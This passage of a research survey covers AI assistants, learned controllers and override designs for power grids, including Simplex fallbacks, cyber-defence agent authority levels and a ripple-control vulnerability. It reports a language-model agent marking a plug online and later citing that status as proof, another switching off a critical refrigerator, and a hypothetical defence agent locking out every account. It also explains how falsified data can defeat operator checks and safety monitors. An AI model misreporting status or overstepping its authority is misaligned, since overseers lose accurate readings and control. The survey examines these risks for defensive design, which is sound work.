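Another experiment in the paper suggests that a more capable agent's failures are harder to predict. The researchers tested the same simple alarm rule with an agent that never acts and one that searches for the best response. The rule gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios with the passive agent and 10 with the active one. When they extended the rule to simulate the loss of lines before the opponent attacked them, the numbers rose to 21 and 13. A passive agent fails for simple reasons, such as an uncorrected overload, while an active agent corrects the simple problems and fails on complicated ones that the rule does not detect.

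The 2023 edition also scored advance warnings, and they decided the result. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the winning company's own account, gives these scores:

| Agent | Total | Operation | Use of renewables | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

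The totals correspond to weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for warnings. If warnings had not been scored, the second-placed agent would have won by about 69 points to 66. When Artelys moved its agent to a more realistic simulator, the agent's score excluding warnings fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. A real grid would probably differ more from the training simulator than the second simulator did.

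The most recent edition listed in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) is also from 2023. It was held in Delft and remade the 2022 problem. In *AI Competitions*, AI4REALNET announced plans for another power-grid competition in 2026, using the same simulation software. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which several agents share control of a grid.

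Agents in the 2021 test always saw the true state of the grid, which is the test's main limitation as evidence about cyberattacks. The opponent could disconnect a line but not falsify a measurement. An agent estimates its confidence from the same measurements it uses to choose actions. If an attacker made an overloaded line look normal, the agent would probably neither correct the overload nor warn anyone. An attacker could also fake overloads to trigger alarms and use up the operator's attention before the real attack.

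### Whether a person can take over

A warning helps only if the person who receives it can do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which uses power grids as an early example, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave people the rare, difficult ones. People normally prepare for difficult cases by handling many ordinary ones, and automation takes that practice away. An operator who has only been watching must also work out what is happening before acting. The better the automation works, the less practice its supervisors get and the more deliberate training they need.

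Marot, Rozier and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks of an AI assistant in a control room. Operators now know their part of the grid in detail, but persuasive recommendations could lead them to stop working problems out for themselves. Learning to run an unfamiliar system can take an operator months, so a company could not restore lost knowledge during an attack. The team recommends that operators train regularly and solve problems by hand.

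Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe a related problem, in which operators who have lost track of events have to intervene without knowing what is wrong or where. Their competition therefore rewarded agents for raising alarms that named the right area. A vague alarm would leave the operator to search the whole grid, and a wrong one could misdirect the search.

Working without an assistant is also risky. Koster reports that TenneT's operators face frequent congestion and must gather information from many separate systems, especially when forecasts are wrong. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites research on the PJM grid in the eastern United States in which computed switching solutions outperformed those based on operators' prior knowledge. An assistant may therefore improve most decisions while making operators less able to manage without it.

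The evidence on takeover is weak. The competitions used a budget in place of a human operator, and Koster observed operators at work and asked experts about new designs. None of these studies tests whether a grid operator can take over from AI during a cyberattack, or how falsified data affects the operator's judgement. The 35 minutes in the competition is an assumption about how much time a person needs.

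A useful experiment would give experienced operators the same overload on a training simulator, after some had worked with an assistant for months and others had worked without one. The researchers could falsify a measurement and record how long each group took to notice, how many followed the wrong recommendation, and how many prevented the blackout. The results would also provide the first realistic estimate of $q$, the chance that an override comes in time and leaves a usable fallback.

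Even a perfectly skilled supervisor can run out of time. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" on an action as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and switching takes a hypothetical two minutes, the operator has to decide within 13. That is too late to start a power plant that needs an hour, or to run a 35-minute study. The operator can accept or reject the assistant's suggestion but has little time to develop an alternative. Assistants are most valuable when time is this short, but that is also when people are least able to check them.

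### Language models managing a home through a power cut

The agents in RTE's competitions choose from a defined set of actions. Agents built on language models can use a much wider range of software, which makes their mistakes more varied. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested nine language models on simulated power cuts in a home.

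Each model controlled the home's devices through Home Assistant, a popular home-automation program. Before the power cut, it had to charge an electric car, whose battery could then supply the home. During the cut, it had to keep critical devices running without emptying the battery. Afterwards, it had to find and repair faults the researchers had introduced. The models received four hours' warning of the cut, one hour's warning or none. There were 810 runs in total, covering 15 variations of each case and two sets of instructions.

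With the basic instructions, the models repaired between 20% and 96% of faults on average. A separate program wrote the second set of instructions to improve performance, but the results were mixed. With the new instructions, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the better models, kept more charge in the car but met only 62% of critical demand during the cut, down from 84%. It repaired 94% of faults with either set, so anyone looking only at repairs would have missed this change.

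Some failures were stranger. GPT-5-nano treated a disaster alert as a software fault and set out to file a bug report. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, switched off a refrigerator that the system had labelled critical. GPT-5-mini found a television plug that had not reconnected, sent a message marking it as online, and later used that status as proof the plug was working.

False status reports are the main concern for control rooms, because an AI agent that can alter the readings people use to supervise it could give them a false picture of the grid even without an attacker. Utilities can prevent this by letting the software request actions but not write measurements, and by checking results with instruments the software cannot access.

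The failure rates are weak evidence about transmission assistants. GridOptions chooses among switching plans and calculates their effects on the grid, so it cannot file a bug report or relabel a device. The study used simulated devices in a single test home and included no cyberattack or human takeover. It also left out the strongest commercial models. Its results are a good reason not to give a language model broad access to control-room software based on a high average score, but they don't show that a narrower tool would be unsafe.

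### How bad advice can pass a human check

An advisory tool has less need for an override than software that acts alone, because a bad recommendation changes nothing on the grid until a person acts on it. Operators can also stop using the tool. As long as they can still do the work by hand, $C$, the harm from a needless override, is small, so even weak evidence of tampering justifies setting the tool aside.

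The argument assumes, however, that the operator has some way to recognise bad advice. Suppose two lines can each safely carry 500 MW. Line A is carrying 450 MW and line B 430 MW, but an attacker has falsified the measurements:

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| True flow before switching | 450 MW | 430 MW |
| Reported flow before switching | 560 MW | 320 MW |
| Predicted flow after switching | 440 MW | 440 MW |
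| True flow after switching | 330 MW | 550 MW |

False readings make line A appear overloaded, so the assistant recommends a switching action that moves 120 MW to line B. The operator tests the action in a simulator, but it starts from the same false readings and wrongly predicts that each line will carry 440 MW. The action instead overloads line B. If line B then disconnects, most of its power may shift to line A, which could carry as much as 880 MW.

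In this example, the assistant worked correctly and the operator checked its advice before acting. The check failed because it used the same measurements as the recommendation. GridOptions shows evidence for and against each option, which helps people notice weak reasoning, but an attacker who controls the measurements also controls the evidence on both sides. AINETUS's planned alert about limited data would help more with missing readings than with plausible false ones.

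An attacker who has compromised the assistant itself can attract less notice by removing the best plans from the list. The remaining plans might all pass a simulation the attacker hasn't tampered with, yet be expensive or leave the grid with little margin for another failure. An operator who sees five plans out of thousands would struggle to notice that a better one was missing.

Operators therefore need at least one check that does not depend on the assistant or its data. Before an important switching action, they could check the flow against a separate meter, as with AGC, or ask a neighbouring operator what its instruments show. They could also make large changes in steps and stop if the measured flows do not change as predicted, although this works only if the attacker cannot falsify the new readings too. These checks take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that could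 cause an outage if the measurements were wrong.

Setting the assistant aside will also become riskier if operators can no longer plan without it. Before GridOptions, TenneT's operators devised all their own switching plans, and those with that experience can presumably still do so, but staff who join later may never learn. A company could test whether its operators have kept this skill by turning the assistant off for an occasional shift in calm conditions and comparing their plans with the ones the software would have recommended.

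## Switching from a learned controller to a simpler fallback

Operators can stop using an advisory tool and work by hand, but if they switch off a learned controller that runs equipment directly, something else may have to take over within a fraction of a second. The usual engineering solution is the Simplex architecture, which keeps a simpler controller ready and uses software to determine when to switch to it. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to test new controllers on equipment that had to stay safe, and *GURU* (2026) lists aircraft and spacecraft among its later uses.

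### The last safe moment to switch

A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment. A fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the equipment within safe limits. A decision module checks the equipment's condition at regular intervals and chooses which controller runs it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do everything the other controller does. For example, a learned controller might earn money by trading a battery's power, while the fallback only protects the battery from damage.

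The decision module has to switch while the equipment is still in a *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the fallback could take over and keep it safe from then on. Waiting until the equipment crosses a limit is too late, because the fallback needs time to work. Similarly, a fast-moving car a metre from a wall is undamaged, but it can no longer brake in time.

Let $x$ be the present state of the equipment, $u$ the command that the learned controller proposes, and $\eta$ the time until the next check. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $R$ the set of recoverable ones. The module may accept the command only if

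$$\text{Reach}_{\le\eta}(x,u)\cap U=\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Reach}_{=\eta}(x,u)\subseteq R$$

The first condition means that the equipment cannot enter an unsafe state before the next check. The second means that it is certain to be in a recoverable state at that check. If either fails, the fallback takes over immediately. Equipment that starts in a recoverable state therefore always reaches the next check in one, so the fallback never starts too late.

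As a hypothetical example, suppose a 50 Hz grid must not fall below 49.5 Hz. In the worst case its frequency falls by 0.2 Hz per second. The decision module checks every 0.5 seconds, and the fallback needs 1 second to stop a fall. If the module keeps the learned controller in charge after a check, the frequency could fall for 0.5 seconds until the next one, then for another second while the fallback takes effect. The module therefore has to switch at

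$$49.5 + 0.2 \times (0.5 + 1) = 49.8 \text{ Hz}$$

| Frequency at this check | Lowest frequency if the module waits for the next check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50.00 Hz | 49.70 Hz | Keep the learned controller |
| 49.85 Hz | 49.55 Hz | Keep the learned controller |
| 49.80 Hz | 49.50 Hz | Switch |
| 49.65 Hz | 49.35 Hz | Too late, since even an immediate switch could end at 49.45 Hz |

Between 49.5 and 49.7 Hz the grid is still within its limit, but the fallback might not be able to keep it there.

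The module must switch to the fallback earlier when the frequency falls faster. In the earlier calculation for a sudden loss of 1.8 GW, the frequency fell by 0.375 Hz per second. At that rate, the formula gives a threshold of 50.06 Hz, which is above the normal frequency, so the learned controller would hardly ever run. If engineers could shorten the time between checks to 0.05 seconds and the fallback's response to 0.3 seconds, the threshold would drop to 49.63 Hz.

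### Tests on a simulated microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage at the solar panels' inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts its output in proportion to a deviation. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the decision module checked it every 3.2 milliseconds.

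Calculating every reachable state that often would take too much computing power. The researchers instead used a barrier certificate, a function $h(x)$ that is negative in every unsafe state and that the fallback never lets fall below zero once it is positive. The module estimates the value of $h$ at the next check from its present value and its rates of change:

$$\hat{h}(x,u) = h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^i$$

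Here $h^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th time derivative of $h$ under the proposed command. The researchers also calculated $\lambda$, the largest error the estimate $\hat{h}$ can have while the voltages and currents stay within set bounds. The module switches when $\hat{h} - \lambda \le 0$, or when a voltage or current might leave those bounds before the next check.

To test the timing, the researchers replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 492.1 volts on average, just below the limit of 494.4 and about three checks, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed it. Switching much earlier would also have been safe, but it would have given up more of the neural network's better performance.

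That benefit was modest here. The neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on which sources were connected, and the fallback took 102 to 116. A needless switch therefore slowed adjustment by about 35 milliseconds. $C$ in the threshold rule is then close to zero, so very weak evidence is enough to justify a switch.

The researchers also attacked the network by searching for small changes to its inputs that would make it choose a harmful command. They tried 100,000 starting states for each of three combinations of power sources and found eight, six and five states, respectively, in which such a change worked. In all of these cases, the voltage left its safe range when the network ran alone but stayed within it when Simplex was active.

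The network ran on a computer outside the campus, and its commands arrived one check late. The decision module and the fallback ran inside the simulator, so safety did not depend on that connection. A real installation would also need to run both locally, so that an attacker who cuts a communication link cannot also cut off the fallback.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof holds only if the decision module receives true measurements, nobody has tampered with the module or the fallback, and the mathematical model matches the equipment. An attacker may be able to violate any of these assumptions.

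In the frequency example, falsifying the reading by 0.2 Hz is enough to make the module choose the wrong controller. If the true frequency is 49.75 Hz but the reading shows 49.95, the module keeps the learned controller in charge, and half a second later the frequency could be 49.65 Hz, too low for the fallback to help. If the two values are reversed, the module switches to the fallback even though the grid is healthy. The module always worked from the true state in the microgrid tests, so they provide no evidence about either attack.

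Tampering with the decision module is simpler still. Lowering its threshold from 49.8 to 49.3 Hz would disable the protection without any visible effect until the frequency fell. This might be easy for an attacker if the module ran on the same ordinary computer as the learned controller.

The model can also become wrong without anyone changing the software. Damare and colleagues derived a separate certificate for each combination of power sources, so if an attacker disconnects the diesel generator, the certificate in use may no longer match the grid. The formula grew from 41 terms for the simplest combination to 92 for the most complex, which is also a reason to doubt that engineers could soon calculate a certificate for a whole transmission grid. In the set-up used for the timing test, their model's voltages differed from the more detailed simulator's by at most 0.38 volts, which is small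 compared with the module's average margin of 2.3 volts. The researchers leave noisy measurements and uncertain models to future work.

An attacker's only aim may be to force the fallback. Suppose 500 batteries supply 2 MW each, and all switch at the same threshold to a fallback that stops them discharging. False readings sent to all of them, or a single real disturbance, would remove 1,000 MW from the grid at once. Each switch would be safe for its battery, but together they could cause an outage. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving sites slightly different thresholds, or by choosing a fallback that holds a battery's output steady for a while before reducing it.

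### Independent sensors, separate hardware and a controlled return

A second frequency meter gives limited protection against an attacker who controls one meter. If the module switches when either meter reads low, the attacker can force a switch, and if it switches only when both read low, the attacker can prevent one. With three meters, the module can use the middle reading, so the attacker has to falsify two meters. For example, when the true frequency is 49.75 Hz and the meters show 49.74, 49.76 and a falsified 50.00, the middle reading is 49.76 and the module switches correctly.

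This works only if no single weakness affects several meters. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern about backup systems failing together is a software fault shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned software and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. If three meters come from one manufacturer and report through the same network, an attacker may be able to compromise all three as easily as one. Independent readings are also harder to find for voltage or a battery's charge than for frequency.

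Isolating the learned controller protects the decision module. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the learned controller and the safety functions on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The learned controller runs in one part on an ordinary operating system. The other part contains the monitor and the fallback, and only that part reads the sensors and commands the motors. An intruder who takes over the learned controller can therefore only propose commands. The fallback can also take over when a command arrives late, which can happen because neural networks have unpredictable running times.

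Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller. They chose a single chip because drones and vehicles have limited room and power. A substation is less constrained and could use two separate computers, which would also protect against a flaw in the hypervisor or a failure of the shared chip.

The return to the learned controller needs its own rule. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make equipment unstable. A common solution is hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for leaving the learned controller and returning to it. The example grid might switch to the fallback at 49.8 Hz and return only after the frequency has stayed above 49.9 Hz for a minute.

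Damare and colleagues used a more precise rule. With $\dot{h}$ for the rate at which the safety margin changes, control returns to the network when

$$h(x) \ge m\,\eta\,|\dot{h}(x)|$$

and the voltages and currents would also stay within their bounds for $m$ checks. The margin should then last for at least $m$ checks at its present rate of change. With $m$ between 2 and 4, the fallback stayed in charge for 7 to 19 checks on average, at most about 60 milliseconds.

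Returning control that quickly is suitable after an ordinary mistake but not after an intrusion. The rule depends only on the physical state of the microgrid, so a compromised controller would regain control within milliseconds and could issue harmful commands again. The voltage would stay within its limits if the proof's assumptions held, but the controller might keep pushing the equipment towards them for hours. After an unexplained switch, it makes more sense for the fallback to stay in charge until a person has checked the software.

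The microgrid design also retrained the network while the fallback was running. With $m$ at 3 or 4, the retrained network no longer failed in any of the cases the researchers had found, but with $m$ at 2 it still failed in some. During a real attack, however, the false measurements could enter the training data, and the network might learn the wrong behavior from them.

Dai and colleagues argue that software should gain autonomy only when every safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a person responsible for escalation. Simplex provides the signal and the action, and three recent designs also specify what people should do.

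### A person who sets the inverter's limits

An attack that halves an inverter's capacity makes the controller's model wrong, and the controller may then command more output than the inverter can deliver. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya, 2026) proposes that software continuously adjust the inverter's output while an operator estimates the damage and decides how cautiously to run the inverter.

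The operator expresses this caution as a number, $\mu$. The inverter has a physical limit and a lower soft limit, $u_{\text{soft}}$, which keeps some capacity in reserve. When the software calculates that it needs an output $u$ above the soft limit, it sends the command

$$u_c = \frac{u + \mu\,u_{\text{soft}}}{1+\mu}$$

The simulation used a physical limit of 0.7 units and a soft limit of about 0.6. If the software requested a hypothetical 0.8 units, $\mu = 1.2$ would reduce the command to 0.69 and $\mu = 10$ would reduce it to 0.62. A larger $\mu$ leaves more capacity in reserve for the next problem but lets the voltage move further from its target.

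Dehghani and colleagues tested the controller on one simulated inverter. The inverter lost half its capacity after 100 seconds and a further 25% after 150 seconds, and demand rose at 200 seconds. The voltage stayed in its acceptable range with $\mu$ at 1.2 after the first loss and 10 after the second. A conventional fault-tolerant controller, which chooses among settings that engineers prepared in advance, let the voltage fall below 90% of its normal value when demand rose.

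No real operator took part, and the simulation applied each new setting at the moment of the loss. In a control room, someone would first have to notice and estimate the damage, and the second loss in the simulation came only 50 seconds after the first. A larger error in that estimate raises the smallest $\mu$ that keeps the inverter below its physical limit.

The software does not rely fully on the operator's estimate either. It gives the estimate a weight between 0 and 1, which grows with the operator's experience and good past results, and gives the remaining weight to the assumption that nothing is damaged. If an operator with a weight of 0.8 correctly reports that 50% of the capacity is left, the controller uses $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 60\%$. It therefore overestimates what the inverter can do, especially when the operator is inexperienced. Hardly any operators have experience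 of cyberattacks, so giving the remaining weight to a pessimistic assumption would probably be safer.

Nobody can approve commands to an inverter one by one, but under this design an operator can still set limits that hold for minutes or hours. The safeguard depends partly on who else can change $\mu$, since an intruder who set it to zero would remove the reserve.

### A right to override with time limits

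*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) addresses fairness rather than cyberattacks. Its method lets people outside the control room interrupt automated systems that treat some residents badly. It is useful here because it specifies who may override a system, for how long, and what runs in its place.

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
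| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2 | Municipal controller | Unfairness, poor access or poor service beyond a set threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | Civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

At each step, the gating algorithm calculates the automated system's next action and a set of indicators, such as a predicted hazard rate and the number of minutes a group has gone without a service. If every indicator is within its threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the algorithm works out which level applies, logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback for that level. It then starts a timer and a review. Only fallbacks that engineers have already validated are allowed. A duty engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible.

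For power, one fallback removes machine learning from the dispatch of power plants. A conventional program takes over and follows a prepared list of responses, keeping the grid able to survive the loss of any single component. The other fallback rotates power cuts among customers, protects clinics and lifts, and limits how unequal the cuts can be. The algorithm measures inequality as

$$D = \frac{h_g/b_g}{h_r/b_r}$$

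where $h$ is the energy a group did not receive, $b$ is its demand, and the subscripts stand for protected customers ($g$) and everyone else ($r$).

Mushkani simulated one day of power shortage with invented data. Without an override, protected customers lost 49.7 MWh and the others lost 26.8, which gave a $D$ of 5.61. Those figures imply that protected customers accounted for about a quarter of demand but bore 65% of the cuts. With the override, protected customers lost 14.2 MWh and the others lost 62.3, and $D$ fell to 0.69. The total cut stayed at 76.5 MWh. The improvement follows largely from the set-up, since the original controller's cost formula disadvantaged protected customers and the fallback limits $D$ directly. The simulation shows that the algorithm works as designed, but it is not evidence about an attack.

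Adapting the method to cyberattacks would require two changes. First, it should switch when it predicts harm, as a Simplex module does, whereas many of the gating algorithm's indicators respond only after harm has begun. That is reasonable for unfairness that builds up over hours, but a threshold such as 30 minutes of lost access in a day is too slow for a falling grid frequency. Second, the timer needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the fallback ended automatically after four hours, an intruder could simply wait, and the Ukrainian companies worked under constraints for months after the 2015 attack. Someone should therefore have to make a new decision when the timer runs out, and the fallback should stay in place until they do.

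### Authority levels for cyber-defence agents

People may also need to override software that defends a network. An agent that detects an intruder can isolate a computer or disable an account much faster than a person can, but it can do the same to a healthy system. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes rules for such agents based on an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, that software may act only under conditions its owner has declared in advance.

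The declaration covers which systems the agent may touch, when, how sensitive their data may be, and which responses it may use. Within those bounds, the agent has one of four levels of authority:

- $s_0$, *advisory*: the agent proposes an action and a person approves it.
- $s_1$, *reversible*: it acts alone, but only in ways that people can undo within a set time, such as isolating one computer.
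- $s_2$, *high-impact*: it takes serious actions that people authorised in advance, with a compulsory review afterwards.
- $s_3$, *halt*: it stops, and its authority shrinks to a minimum.

The owner has to estimate how likely a person is to step in successfully:

$$P_{\text{int}} = \Pr(T \le \tau_O)$$

Here $T$ is the time a qualified person takes to override the agent, and $\tau_O$ is the time allowed. The probability varies with the agent's level of authority and over time. Kang and colleagues would estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts, whether the override channels worked, and who was on call. It is similar to $q$, the chance that an override comes in time and leaves a usable fallback, except that $P_{\text{int}}$ covers only the timing.

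Suppose staff respond in time in 170 of 200 daytime drills and 10 of 20 at night. $P_{\text{int}}$ is then 85% by day and 50% by night. If the fallback works 90% of the time, $q$ is about 0.77 by day and 0.45 by night. With $B$ at 200 times $C$, the threshold for overriding is 0.65% by day and 1.1% by night. The earlier alarm, with a 0.94% chance of being genuine, would justify an override by day but not at night. The weaker night response is a poor reason to leave suspicious software running until morning, so the owner should limit the agent to $s_0$ or $s_1$ at night or improve the on-call arrangements. Twenty night drills are also too few to estimate $P_{\text{int}}$ precisely.

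A qualified person must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, and halting it must not open new routes for an attacker. The owner must rehearse undoing the agent's actions and suspend the agent's authority if a rehearsal fails. The agent's logs must go to a store that the agent cannot rewrite.

Kang and colleagues applied their rules on paper to two hypothetical failures in a security operations centre, not a grid, and did not build or run such an agent. In the first, an agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and isolates an important server. Staff can intervene in time and undo the action, but the agent should not have acted, because nobody had told it about the transfer. In the second, clocks drift during maintenance and many logins fail. An agent mistakes this for an attack and locks out every account in the organisation before people become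 involved. Kang and colleagues propose removing that power from the agent and requiring two people to approve such actions. In a grid control room, a similar lockout could leave operators unable to command the grid during an attack.

The rules make agents more cautious during maintenance, when unusual activity is often legitimate. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the attack on the Polish heating plant happened while contractors were at work, and the staff blamed the contractors for it. An attacker could take advantage of a predictable period of reduced protection. A reasonable compromise would be to keep small, reversible actions available during maintenance and withdraw only the serious ones.

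The evidence for the designs comes from simulators, laboratory equipment and written scenarios, and none of it from a working grid:

| Design | Status | What the test or evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Damare and colleagues | Tested on a real-time simulator | Hostile inputs to the neural network, but none to the decision module |
| Nesti and colleagues | Tested on a pendulum and a rover | Failures of the learned controller |
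| Dehghani and colleagues | Tested in simulation | Lost inverter capacity, with no real operator |
| Mushkani | Tested in simulation with invented data | Unfair power cuts, with no attack |
| Kang and colleagues | Proposed only | Two written scenarios |

### How drastic a fallback should be

A timely switch can still fail if the fallback does too little. Wu and Rodriguez (2026), in *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, tested one fallback at several strengths in a simulated military vehicle that had to run its equipment on battery power for 45 minutes with the engine off. The software must choose which loads to disconnect, as grid-control software does, although this is not a grid study and the figures do not describe a particular vehicle.

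The vehicle has critical loads, such as sensors and radios, and non-critical ones, such as climate control. Its software begins to disconnect non-critical loads when the battery's charge falls to 65%, and the mission fails at 20%. In the main attack, a false reading overstates the charge by up to 50 percentage points between minutes 10 and 40, so the software keeps non-critical loads running too long. The battery holds 24 kWh and supplied about 20 kW on average in the undefended run. At that rate, each 10 points of overstatement delays the disconnection by 2.4/20 hours, or about seven minutes.

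As a defence, software calculates a second estimate of the charge from the power leaving the battery. If the two values disagree for five seconds, the fallback disconnects a fixed share of the non-critical load for the rest of the mission. This check missed exaggerations of the charge smaller than about 4 points, but these shortened the battery's endurance by less than 2%. An attacker who also falsified the power measurements might avoid detection entirely, and Wu and Rodriguez leave such coordinated attacks to future work.

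They measured endurance and a lost-load cost that counts each unit of missing critical supply ten times as heavily as a non-critical one:

| Case | Endurance | Lost-load cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.00 min | 0.021 |
| Attack, no defence | 42.90 min | 0.053 |
| Attack, 20% disconnected | 44.54 min | 0.022 |
| Attack, 40% disconnected | 45.00 min | 0.023 |
| Attack, 60% disconnected | 45.00 min | 0.034 |
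| Attack, 80% disconnected | 45.00 min | 0.045 |
| Attack, 100% disconnected | 45.00 min | 0.056 |

Disconnecting 20% of the non-critical load did not save the mission, which failed 28 seconds before the end even though the software detected the attack early. Disconnecting 40% of the non-critical load, or about 15% of the vehicle's total load at the start, was enough. Disconnecting all of it also allowed the vehicle to complete the mission, but raised the lost-load cost slightly above that of having no defence.

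The best setting depends on the measure. The 20% setting looks marginally better than 40% on lost-load cost, because a failure in the last half-minute leaves little demand unserved, but it is the only one of the five settings that fails on endurance. Designers therefore have to decide what the fallback must achieve before they choose its strength. For a military vehicle, completing the mission presumably comes first. A utility might prioritize keeping hospitals supplied or preventing a collapse of the whole grid.

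Overcorrection also causes harm more directly on a grid than in the vehicle. If a grid were short by 600 MW, disconnecting 200 MW of load would leave the frequency falling, while disconnecting 1,500 MW would create a 900 MW surplus and drive the frequency up, possibly far enough for generators to disconnect automatically. Shedding load in blocks, with a new measurement after each one, lets the fallback adjust how much it disconnects. This takes time and works only if the measurements between blocks are genuine.

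## Remote shut-off signals and safety controllers: when the override is attacked

Many fallbacks work by switching equipment off, so an attacker who can send the shut-off command can stop the equipment without defeating the software that normally runs it. German grid operators can send such a command to solar and wind farms through radio ripple control, a broadcast system that switches power plants, heat pumps and street lamps on or off. They use it to reduce output when a region produces more power than its lines can carry.

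In December 2024, security researchers Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette told a hacker conference in Hamburg that the receivers could not distinguish a genuine command from a forged one. They had first planned to use a city's street lamps as a giant screen, then asked whether the same system could cause a blackout, according to their written account, Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025).

### Why operators use a one-way broadcast

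One company, EFR, runs the system from two transmitters in Germany and one in Hungary. EFR says it serves 350 energy-industry customers and controls more than 1.3 million receivers. The method is a radio version of a technique about a century old, in which utilities sent switching signals along the power lines.

Broadcasting is cheap and simple. Wireless Netcontrol, which sells the technology, says in its press release *Funkrundsteuerung integrierbar* that one transmitter can reach thousands of receivers at once. The receivers need no internet connection or mobile network, so a command can still arrive when a storm or flood has knocked those out.

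A one-way channel also has a security advantage. The receiver sends nothing back, so an intruder at a wind farm cannot use the channel to reach other sites. Attackers in Poland did reach other sites through a two-way backup link. But with a one-way channel the operator gets no confirmation and has to infer from measured power flows whether the plants responded.

The more serious weakness is the lack of authentication, which means receivers don't check that a command comes from someone entitled to send it. Anyone whose signal reaches a receiver can switch off the plant it controls or switch on a load. Bräunlein and Melette demonstrated this at close range on a small solar installation, whose output fell from about 2.5 kW to zero within seconds. An attack across a region would be far harder, because the attacker would have to overpower EFR's signal throughout the area. The researchers think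 a hostile state would more plausibly take over EFR's own systems.

### How much power is exposed

Neither EFR nor the German regulator could tell the researchers how much power the receivers control. The researchers estimated 60 GW in Germany alone, made up of about 20 GW of loads and 40 GW of solar and wind power.

The estimate is firmest for plants between 30 and 100 kW, which must by law be remotely controllable and most of which use ripple control. Larger plants also need a two-way link, so many might no longer depend on the broadcast. But the researchers found a video of four receivers controlling 80 MW at one large solar park, and documents in which utilities specified receivers for plants above 100 kW. For wind, they relied on five companies that EFR had named as examples, and they could not confirm that all five still used the system.

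To judge what such a loss would do, they calculated that an imbalance of 18 GW would move the frequency of a fully loaded European grid by 1 Hz. That agrees well with an event in 2021, when Poland unexpectedly lost about 3 GW and the frequency fell by 0.16 Hz. Automatic disconnection of customers begins at 49 Hz on the European grid. Applying the same ratio to other losses gives:

| Sudden loss | Share of the 60 GW estimate | Approximate frequency afterwards |
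|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 5% | 49.84 Hz (recorded in 2021) |
| 6 GW | 10% | 49.67 Hz |
| 10 GW | 17% | 49.44 Hz |
| 18 GW | 30% | 49.00 Hz |

There are good reasons to doubt that an attacker could achieve the scenario in the last row. The 60 GW appears to be based largely on the plants' rated capacity, but solar farms produce nothing at night and seldom reach full output together. Rogue transmitters would cover only part of the country. The ratio is also uncertain at this scale, because 18 GW is six times the loss in the 2021 event.

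A smaller loss could still be dangerous, because power flowing in from elsewhere to replace it might overload lines. In 2006, operators switched off one line to let a cruise ship pass, and the lines that took over its load failed one after another. Experts cited in DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) think an attacker would need to control 6 to 10 GW of solar power to cause a serious impact, far less than 18 GW.

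Albert Moser, a professor at RWTH Aachen University whom *Der Spiegel* consulted, said that "an attack of this magnitude" could cause the first Europe-wide blackout. He took the size of the attack as given, but that is the most doubtful part of the argument. Bräunlein and Melette, who say they are not experts in grid stability, write that the attack could also cause regional outages, for which the evidence is considerably better than for a Europe-wide blackout.

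### EFR's reply and the slow replacement

The researchers are the main source for EFR's response. They say the company cooperated at first and acknowledged that the signals were unencrypted, a weakness that university researchers had identified in 2013. EFR had developed an encrypted version by 2015, but no customer would pay for it. When the researchers mentioned the receivers at large power plants, EFR answered that large plants should not have them, and it later told customers to stop using them there.

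EFR's lawyers then tried to prevent the talk. Hours before it began, EFR publicly denied that the attack was possible. According to the researchers, an earlier letter from the lawyers had conceded that it could work with many suitable transmitters. The two statements conflict less if EFR meant that nobody could assemble the transmitters in practice, but that would not address the concern that someone could take over EFR's own transmitters.

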